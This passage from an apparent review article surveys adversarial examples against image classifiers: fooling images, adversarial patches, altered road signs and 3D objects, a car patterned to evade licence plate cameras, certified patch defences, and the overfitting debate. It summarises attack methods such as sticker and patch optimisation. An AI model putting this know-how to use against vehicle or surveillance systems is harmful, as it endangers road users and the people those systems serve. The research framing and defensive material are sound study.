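| Softmax, no hidden layers | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | none wrong |

Separate outputs helped because they can all be low at once, which softmax rules out. The radial basis function (RBF) network avoided errors because each of its units responds more weakly the further the image is from a stored centre. A weighted sum instead keeps growing as the image moves further in the direction of the weights.

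RBF units offer this protection but generalise poorly, because images that people consider equivalent can be far apart in pixel space. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks of this kind, but those that could resist perturbations fitted even their training data badly.

The noise in this test was also unlike any real picture. Its values had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them were outside the 0 to 1 range of MNIST pixels. Large values alone can produce large scores.

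Noise alone does not let an attacker choose the class. On CIFAR-10, about half of a convolutional network's errors on noise were "frog" and none were "airplane". But taking one step along the gradient from a noise sample produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. An attacker can try again with new noise if the step fails, so fooling this network did not require a long evolutionary search.

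Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to reject noise. Its error rate on noise fell to zero, but a noise sample altered by one gradient sign step could still fool it.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the result about scaled-up images that Pearce and colleagues cite. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within region l its scores are weighted sums of the pixels:

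f(x) = V_l x + a_l.

Suppose that no V_l has two identical rows, which would mean two classes with exactly the same weights. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that

p_k(αx) ≥ 1 − ε.

As α grows, the confidence tends to 100%.

The proof follows the straight line from the origin through x. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left, and beyond some point it stays in one region. There, every score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps widening. For example, if two classes have scores 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 3, the first class gets 95% confidence at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20.

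Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger. Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF network's probabilities instead approach an even split between the classes as the input moves away from all the training points.

The theorem does not guarantee that any valid picture will get high confidence, because pixel values stop at 1. It also covers only networks whose scores are weighted sums within each region. These include most convolutional networks but not vision transformers, whose attention layers multiply parts of the input together.

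Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the values to between 0 and 1 to make valid images. Across four datasets, the networks still classified 98.7% to 99.9% of these images with more than 95% confidence.

They also tried two training methods to fix the problem. One penalises confidence on noise images. The other searches around each noise image for the point where confidence is highest and penalises confidence there. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

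| Test images | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on the worst point near noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The second method lowered confidence on altered noise without raising the test error. It did not change confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like the training images. Training on noise therefore reduces confidence on images that resemble noise, much as retraining on evolved patterns taught AlexNet to recognise those patterns.

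### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues gave a more general explanation. The networks they fooled are discriminative models, which learn p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. Such a model divides the whole space of images among the classes, so a class's region may be much larger than the part its training images occupy. A synthetic image deep inside that region can get high confidence while resembling none of the class's training images.

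A generative model learns the joint probability of image and label,

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x).

A generative model also estimates p(x), the probability of the image itself. If p(x) is very low, a program can ignore the label. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this idea because generative models in 2014 could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

The strongest support comes from experiments on MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate generative model on each digit and classified an image by which model gave it the highest likelihood. They then started from noise and used gradient ascent to raise a classifier's probability for a chosen digit to 90%. This produced unrecognisable images for both a standard network and one trained to resist attacks. The generative classifier did not assign such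 high confidence to unrecognisable images.

Softmax does not reflect how low the scores are overall, so Schott and colleagues added a small constant to every digit's likelihood before dividing by the total. This evens out the probabilities when all the likelihoods are tiny. The same constant did not help an ordinary network, so the generative models were essential to the result. On CIFAR-10, however, a preliminary version of the model classified only 54% of test images correctly.

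For photographs, a low p(x) proved to be an unreliable sign that an image was unlike the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits it needed to encode a picture, with fewer bits meaning a higher p(x). CIFAR-10 test images took 3.46 bits per colour value, but pictures of house numbers took only 2.39. A rule that rejected images with low p(x) would therefore have rejected the animals and trucks in CIFAR-10 before the house numbers. Other types of generative model had the same fault.

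Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a reason why generative models can assign high likelihoods to images unlike their training data. The most probable single outcome can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. So they tested whether likelihoods were typical rather than just high, which caught several of the difficult cases.

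Generative training also gives little weight to the label. Encoding a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,600 bits at the rate above, while encoding its class takes at most 3.3. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used this difference to explain why such models often classify poorly. Their models also assigned a higher likelihood to blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes than to the real photographs. On MNIST, the models correctly assigned blends a much lower likelihood. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and its likelihood check always succeeded on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

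Later results are more encouraging. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, trained one network to model images and labels together, which improved its detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers also perform better when test images differ from the training data. Classifiers built on diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, still need too much computation to be practical. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation fits the results on MNIST, but for photographs a model of p(x) has not been enough by itself.

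### Fooling and detection in recent work

Newer networks are still easy to fool. SPOOF, a method from Gupta and colleagues, starts with a black picture, sets one colour value of one pixel at random, and keeps the change if the chosen class becomes more probable. The table gives median confidence across the ImageNet classes after 50,000 tries per class.

| Network | Evolved pixels | Regular patterns | SPOOF |
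|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.91% | 99.15% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.51% | 81.82% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 99.49% | 92.41% | 99.61% |

SPOOF changed less than 4% of the pixels, so most of each picture was still black. The vision transformer, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with SPOOF, reaching a median confidence of 95% after 13,700 tries. The theorem about ReLU networks does not cover the vision transformer, so it cannot fully explain fooling images.

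Models without a fixed list of classes have a similar weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger (2023) made single images that CLIP matched strongly with many captions, although people found the images unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested whether detectors can catch such failures. The attack starts from a correctly classified photograph and reverses the usual budget by requiring the change to exceed a minimum size while the label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept the original label at nearly 100% confidence after changes with an L2 norm of 16, which is 32 times the usual budget. In a pilot with five people, 85% of answers were correct for unaltered pictures. For pictures changed by that amount, 8% were correct and 83% were "cannot tell", though there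 were only 12 answers at that level.

Detectors based on the network's confidence or raw scores flagged none of these images. A detector that measures how far a late layer's activity is from its usual values flagged all of them, with a threshold meant to reject 5% of ordinary pictures. It also flagged every image with a change of size 1, although people recognised those images as easily as the originals, so it was probably responding to traces of the attack and not to whether the picture made sense.

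The detector failed once Borji added a small penalty for unusual activity in that layer to the attack. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, while the attack still worked at least 99% of the time. A second detector fitted to different data failed in the same way, so the attacker did not need the exact detector. Training against small perturbations did not help either, as a network with 45% robust accuracy still classified the unrecognisable images with high confidence every time.

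## Adversarial patches and altered physical objects

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern that changes a classifier's prediction wherever someone places it in a scene. Its maker gives up invisibility in return for a patch that works in many scenes, including ones the maker has never seen, and that can work when printed and placed in front of a camera.

A patch attack restricts the area that may change, whereas a perturbation budget restricts how much each pixel may change. Pixels inside the patch can take any value, and those outside it stay the same. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also work on many photographs, but they alter every pixel, so the attacker needs access to the image file, while a patch attack requires access only to the scene.

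### Training a patch on random scenes

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, searched for the patch p̂ that maximises an average:

p̂ = arg max_p E_(x, l, t) [log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))].

Here ŷ is the class the attacker wants, such as "toaster". The function A rotates and rescales the patch p according to a transformation t, then pastes it into a photograph x at location l. E is the average over random photographs, locations and transformations.

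In each round, a program randomly picks photographs and a position, size and angle for the patch in each one. It then pastes in the patch and adjusts the patch's pixels by gradient ascent, as in the third method for making fooling images.

The logarithm favours patches that work fairly well everywhere. Suppose patch A gives "toaster" a probability of 90% in half of all placements and 1% in the other half, while patch B gives it 40% in every placement. Patch A has the higher average probability, at 45.5%. But its average log-probability is −2.36, compared with −0.92 for patch B, so training would select patch B.

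Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced averaging over random views in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and called it expectation over transformation. A perturbation computed for one view often stops working when the camera moves, so they optimised for a range of views. Brown and colleagues averaged over photographs as well as views, which keeps the patch from depending on a particular background.

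### Tests of the toaster patch

In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the network classified a new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

One pair of photographs cannot show how often the attack works. They therefore also pasted patches digitally at random positions in ImageNet pictures, using 400 pictures for each patch size, and compared four cases:

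- a patch trained on five networks and tested on the same five
- a patch trained and tested on a single network
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on a fifth
- an ordinary picture of a toaster, as a control.

The trained patches were far more effective than the picture of a toaster. If the networks had labeled images "toaster" just because a toaster was in view, the picture should have worked about as well.

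The patch also worked on the fifth network, so its effect does not depend only on chance details of the weights in the networks used to make it. However, all five networks were trained on ImageNet photographs, so the weakness could still come from that dataset.

The patch was less effective on Demitasse, another company's image recognition app, where it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues had not adjusted the colours for printing, so the weak result may be due to the printer as well as the unfamiliar model. They also advised readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

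An adversarial patch can be made to look harmless. Brown and colleagues trained one to resemble a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. People who notice such a sticker may take it for art.

### An error of the network or of the task

Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's success to the way people set up image classification. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct.
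2. To match the labels, a network has to learn to detect the most salient item, meaning the one that stands out most.
3. An attacker can make a pattern that is more salient to the network than real objects are.
4. The network therefore reports the pattern and ignores everything else.

The dataset gives each image one label, and training on such labels plausibly rewards a network for picking out the most prominent item. The control with the toaster picture fits the claim that a patch can be more salient than a real object. But Brown and colleagues did not measure salience separately from the success of the attack, and if "more salient" only means "raises the toaster score by more", the explanation restates the result.

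The confidence figures do not show whether the network ignores the banana. Suppose the banana's score is 10, the patch gives "toaster" a score of 15, and every other class scores far lower. Softmax then gives "toaster" a confidence of 99.3% and "banana" 0.7%, even if the banana's score has not changed. Comparing the banana's score with and without the patch would show whether the patch weakened the response to the banana or only produced a higher score for something else.

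According to the salience argument, the mistake is partly due to the task, because the network can give only one label. If a real toaster were next to the banana, "toaster" would be a fair answer, since the photograph would show both. But the photograph with the sticker contains no toaster. The one-label limit may explain why the network labels the sticker instead of the banana, but calling the sticker a toaster is the network's error, much like high confidence in a fooling image. A network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class could also report the banana, but it would still be wrong about the toaster.

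Object detectors help to test the argument because they draw a box around each object and label each box, so objects do not compete for a single label. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the picture. Other researchers have since trained patches to hide objects from detectors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a pedestrian with a sheet of A4 paper attached to their chest was filmed from a moving car. The detector found the person with over 0.9 confidence when the paper was blank, but did not find them at all when the patch was printed on it.

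This shows that patches can work even when objects do not compete for a single label, so the salience argument cannot explain all of them. It does not directly contradict the prediction, because a patch that hides people is trained for a different purpose than a toaster patch.

Written labels that mislead CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, are a borderline case of adversarial patches. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a paper note with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple. CLIP recognised the apple without the note, but gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7% when the note was attached. The note is visible and localised like a patch, but people can read it, and nobody had to optimise it.

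The word "iPod" is in the picture. Captions often repeat words that appear in an image, so responding to writing helps CLIP with the task it was trained on. Its answer is clearly wrong as a name for the object in the photograph, but if the task is to choose the best caption, the mistake is partly that CLIP gives the word too much weight.

### Objects that mislead from many angles

An attacker can also alter the object being classified. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. The glasses could make the wearer pass for a chosen person, but each pair had to be made for one wearer's face. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, note that pose, distance and lighting varied little in tests of the glasses.

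Athalye and colleagues wanted objects that would mislead a classifier from many angles. They started with a digital 3D model and optimised the colours on its surface. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant:

picture = M × colours + b.

Gradients can therefore pass back from the classifier's output through the image to the object's surface. During training, the program sampled new poses and recomputed M and b for each. It also varied distance and lighting, and simulated camera noise and printer colour errors. A penalty on visible colour differences kept the object looking like the original.

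"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (Athalye et al., 2018) reports tests of a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a 3D-printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. Each was photographed 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier correctly identified the turtle in only 2% of its photographs and the baseball in 10%, but it identified unaltered prints correctly every time. In simulation, 200 altered objects were given the intended wrong label in 83.4% of random views on average. Fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally required a larger, more noticeable change to the object.

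Eykholt and colleagues altered real road signs. They combined photographs of signs from different distances and angles with artificial changes in brightness and position, and searched for one pattern that would fool a classifier across all of them. They used a mask to confine the changes to shapes that resembled graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. They produced black and white stickers for a stop sign, and also made stickers for household objects.

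| Altered object | Intended wrong answer | Test | Share given the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-printed turtle | rifle | 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball | espresso | 100 photographs | 59% |
| Stop sign with stickers | 45 mph speed limit | 15 fixed camera positions | 100% |
| Stop sign with stickers | 45 mph speed limit | frames from a moving car | 84.8% |
| Microwave with one sticker | phone | 10 fixed camera positions | 90% |
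| Coffee mug with a sticker | cash machine | 14 fixed camera positions | 71.4% |

The network that misclassified the stop sign was small, with three convolutional layers. It distinguished 17 kinds of American sign and classified 91% of its test images correctly. Some of its errors were by narrow margins. From five feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, for example, it assigned 37% confidence to the speed limit sign and 31% to the stop sign.

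In all these tests, the attackers had access to the classifier's weights. Attackers can also alter the camera instead of the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with small dots that goes on the camera, so one sticker can affect every object of a chosen kind that the camera sees.

### The dispute over moving cameras

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had already argued that attacks on road signs would fail because a car sees a sign from many distances. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack made almost no difference there.

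The test had two weaknesses. Lu and colleagues computed each perturbation for a single view, a problem that expectation over transformation addresses. The detector also missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack could not have made its results at that distance much worse.

The same group, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), responded to the sticker experiment in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the experiment's original photographs and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

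Their explanation was that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a classifier and cropped each sign out of the picture before classifying it. Careful cropping and resizing remove much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are never perfectly placed, so the pattern's position in the box varies. The classifiers also received crops of only 32 × 32 pixels, in which a few stickers may cover much of the useful detail.

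Cropping explains only part of the attack's success. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced their manual crops with partly random ones, the small classifier still gave the intended wrong answer 70% of the time and some wrong answer 90% of the time.

In their reply, Lu and colleagues said there was no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry soon made physical objects that did, which they described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Their attack worked on both YOLO and Faster R-CNN but needed large perturbations. A moving camera therefore defeats many patterns made for one view, but an attacker can overcome this by planning for many views and accepting a more visible change.

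### Tests on cars and surveillance cameras

Most of these experiments used research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. A larger test suggests that such attacks do not carry over well from one car to another.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They made stickers to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, using three published methods and two open detectors, and drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph, three times for each of the 30 combinations. The stickers worked every time in two combinations, both involving the stop sign function of the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the papers that introduced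 the methods had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the attacks between research models.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

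Suppose, for simplicity, that a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability each time will hide it throughout the approach about 35% of the time, because 0.9 to the power 10 is about 0.35. If the car instead has a 10% chance of detecting a fake sign each time, it will detect the sign at least once in about 65% of approaches.

Memory does not fully explain the results, though, because the car that failed had memory and the only car without it resisted every attack. The attackers also did not know which detection models the cars used, and stickers made for one detector may not work on another.

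An attack that makes a car's detector miss its target may not change what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% misdetection but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also includes tracking, planning and control.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes several attacks that use light to fool sign classifiers. In one experiment, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier classified it as 80 km/h. Another group made patches that shine only in a car's headlights, so they are hard to notice by day. These experiments show that attacks can work without printed patterns, but not how often cars on sale would make the same mistakes.

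In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera from Flock, which makes licence plate readers, to try to stop the software from recognising the car. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen said the pattern worked and that the project's patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms in private tests. The demonstration does not establish a success rate because it has no published measurements, such as the number of passes and failures or a comparison with the same car without the pattern.

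Patterns can also disrupt systems that estimate distance rather than classify or detect objects. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views of a scene. A checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of it appear closer than it was, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Ordinary fences with regular stripes can cause similar errors. The fault also affects conventional algorithms that do not use AI, so it is not specific to neural networks.

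### Proving that a patch cannot succeed

Attackers who know how a defence works can often get around it, but a certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no attack of a stated kind can change the classifier's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a certified defence that works with any image classifier.

PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks. Because the patch's location is unknown, it uses enough masks that at least one will hide the whole patch wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For example, on a row of six pixels with a patch two pixels wide, three masks are enough if each is three pixels wide and they start at pixels 1, 3 and 4.

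The program then follows three steps:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked picture whose label differs from the majority and add every mask to it in turn. If its label never changes, return that label.
3. If no picture passes this test, return the majority label.

A separate program certifies a test image by applying every possible pair of masks to the unaltered picture. If the classifier is right every time, no single patch of the planned size can make PatchCleanser misclassify that image.

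Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image. Some mask M hides the patch completely, so the attacked image with M is the same as the original with M. The classifier labels that masked image correctly, even when a further mask is added, so a wrong label cannot be unanimous in step 1. A wrong label cannot pass step 2 either, because adding M would hide the patch and restore the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the label under M differs from it and passes step 2, so the program never reaches step 3.

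The PatchCleanser defence classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. For 62.1% of pictures, its classification was provably correct under any attack using a square patch that covers 2% of the pixels, even if the attacker knows the defence and all the model's weights. Earlier defences with such guarantees had reached only about 55% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The classifier labels the certified pictures correctly with any two masks in place, so the rest of each picture contains enough information for the correct answer. If a small patch fools the undefended classifier on one of these pictures, it does so by adding misleading evidence, since covering a small part of the object would not be enough.

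The guarantee does not cover patches larger than the planned size. Checking a picture also requires its true label, so the certified figure estimates reliability on a test set and does not guarantee the result for a new photograph. *MRCert* (2026) extends masking to pictures that may already contain a patch when the system receives them.

Masking works less well when a small detail determines the class, as with speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80, which look the same once a mask hides the digits. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. The smaller of their two networks misclassified about 3% of signs when the mask was near the edge, but 50%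 to 59% when it was over the centre.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs with pairs of masks already in place, often over the centre. This raised the certified share to 53.5% for the smaller network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50. They also tested actual patches, optimised against the undefended classifiers and added digitally. The normally trained ResNet-50 classified 74.6% of the patched signs correctly with PatchCleanser, compared with 76.6% without any defence. The retrained version classified 85.7% correctly with PatchCleanser, but its accuracy on unaltered signs was 2.4 percentage points lower.

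## The argument that these errors are overfitting

When a classifier does well on ordinary photographs but fails on slightly altered ones, overfitting is an obvious suspect. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that early explanations of adversarial examples focused on overfitting and on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. The overfitting argument has four steps:

1. A flexible model can fit the same training images in many different ways.
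2. The training images therefore leave open what the model does between and beyond them.
3. Adversarial inputs lie in those regions.
4. More training images or stronger regularisation would leave the model less freedom, so they should remove the errors.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The fourth needs the extra assumption that more images or a preference for simpler rules would constrain the model where attackers search. An adversarial example is very close to a real photograph, but may differ from it in a way that real photographs almost never differ from each other. Training on more photographs would then do little to help the model classify it.

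People also mean different things by "overfitting", and each meaning leads to different predictions.

| Meaning of "overfitting" | Which classifiers should be vulnerable | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A gap between training and test error | Those that do much better on training images than on new ones | Anything that closes the gap |
| Memorised label noise | Those that fit wrong labels in the training set, even if their test error stays low | Correcting the labels, or ending training before the model fits them |
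| Poor generalisation in the wide sense | Those whose rule fails on images unlike the training data | Different images or a different method, but not necessarily more of the same images |

### Vulnerable classifiers without a gap

Szegedy and colleagues trained a heavily regularised linear classifier on MNIST that did about equally badly on training and test digits, yet an attacker could still make it misclassify every training digit. This is a counterexample to the idea that a gap between training and test accuracy causes these errors.

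Regularisation did make the attack harder, but it also reduced accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers that differed only in the strength of weight decay. As weight decay increased, the distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, while test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how vulnerable a classifier is. The least regularised linear classifier had a gap of 0.7 percentage points and a network with two hidden layers had one of 1.6 points, but the attack needed almost the same distortion for both, 0.062 and 0.058. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the network's training digits, so the network had not simply memorised their exact pixel values.

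### Transfer between networks

An adversarial input transfers when it fools a model it was not built for. If adversarial inputs came from accidents of one training run or training set, they should rarely fool a network trained in a different run or on different data.

Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, while B had larger hidden layers. All three had a test error of about 2%. For each network, they then altered the test digits to fool it and tested the other two on the altered digits.

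With the smallest changes that worked, transfer between the halves was weak. Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other half, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of about the same size. Such changes only just cross one network's decision boundary, so they easily fall short of another's. Szegedy and colleagues therefore enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, which gave these error rates:

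| Test digits | Network A (first half) | Network B (first half) | Network C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Altered to fool C | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Digits altered to fool one network caused at least eight times as many errors as noise did in a second network trained on a separate set of images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one choice of training images.

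Digits altered to fool the linear classifier without a gap also caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% in two networks with hidden layers, although both networks had classified the original training digits perfectly. Random noise about twice as large as these alterations caused error rates of only 5% and 4.3%. Two classifiers can therefore share a weakness even if only one of them fits its training data closely.

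Different models often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a maxout network, then tested them on a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would have matched about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that overfitting cannot easily explain this, because models with a lot of spare capacity would not be expected to classify unfamiliar inputs in the same way.

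Transfer is also strong in more recent networks. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), an attack on one CIFAR-10 network made it misclassify 2,336 images. Four other networks, all ResNets, also misclassified 82% to 91% of those images. They might have misclassified some of them anyway, but the attack lowered their accuracy by 39 to 56 percentage points.

### Averaging twelve networks

Averaging the outputs of many networks usually reduces overfitting, because quirks that differ between networks tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, varying the random starting weights, the order of training images and the units switched off by dropout. When an attack on the whole group could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, the averaged classifier still misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits. The error rate was 87.9% when the attack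 used only one member's gradients.

The attack on one member is the more informative result because it rules out a quirk of that member's training run as the cause. Averaging with the other eleven networks should have corrected such a weakness. However, averaging could not have removed a chance pattern in the training set that all twelve networks had learnt. Since they were all trained on the same digits, the experiment doesn't rule out that kind of overfitting.

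### A tilted decision boundary

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the most detailed case that these errors are overfitting. They argued that a decision boundary can separate the training images well and still pass very close to them if it tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary.

A picture with two pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the first pixel is 0.2 in every cat and 0.8 in every dog, while the second is always 0.5. One classifier answers "dog" if

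x₁ − 0.5 > 0,

and another if

(x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5) > 0.

Both classifiers label every cat and dog correctly. An attacker has to change a picture by at least 0.3 to fool the first. The second has a steeply tilted boundary, so a change of about 0.03, nearly all of it in the second pixel, is enough. No test on ordinary pictures would reveal the difference, because the second pixel never varies in them.

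Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary usually changes a few answers. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many answers change when the data follow a bell curve. If the variance in the tilt direction is a millionth of the variance across the untilted boundary, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers.

They measured tilt against the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns a picture to the class whose average image is closer. Their other classifiers were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the flat boundary that has the widest margin.

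In one experiment, the left half of each picture was random noise and the right half was all black or all white, depending on the class. An SVM trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learnt to ignore the left half. The only way to change its answer was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour. This changes the picture's true class, so the classifier had no adversarial examples.

Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise but kept the labels. No rule can predict those labels, so the lowest error possible on new pictures was 2.5%. With regularisation, the SVM had a training error of 2.2%, and its boundary tilted by about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the training error fell to zero, the tilt reached about 87 degrees, and barely visible changes could fool the classifier. In this case overfitting caused the vulnerability, and regularisation prevented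 most of it.

A classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s showed a similar pattern. As regularisation weakened over seven levels, the tilt grew from about 4 to 83 degrees. The test error was lowest at an intermediate level. At the three weakest levels, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the weights came to look like random noise. The changes needed to fool the classifier also became smaller. Proper regularisation removed the strongest adversarial examples, but weaker ones remained even at the level with the lowest test error.

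The remedy's effect depended on how the researchers prepared the images. When they rescaled each pixel by how much it varied and chose the level of regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the test error was 1.2%, but the tilt was about 86 degrees. Whitening, another common rescaling method, gave a test error of 1.5% and a tilt of almost exactly 90 degrees. Rescaling magnifies directions in which the images barely vary, so a classifier can give them large weights with little penalty. These classifiers did well on new digits but were still extremely easy to fool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a gap between training and test error causes the problem.

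Tanay and Griffin offered the extension to deep networks only as a hypothesis. They based it on the resemblance between the noise-like perturbations that fool overfitted SVMs and those that fool GoogLeNet, and added that nobody yet knew how to regularise deep networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) went further, conjecturing that training on attacked images removes the tilt. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), Tanay and Griffin acknowledged that adversarial examples challenge the common belief that good generalisation and robustness to small changes go together.

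### Memorised label noise

A network can fit wrong labels in its training data and still classify new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting. However, this overfitting may make the network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

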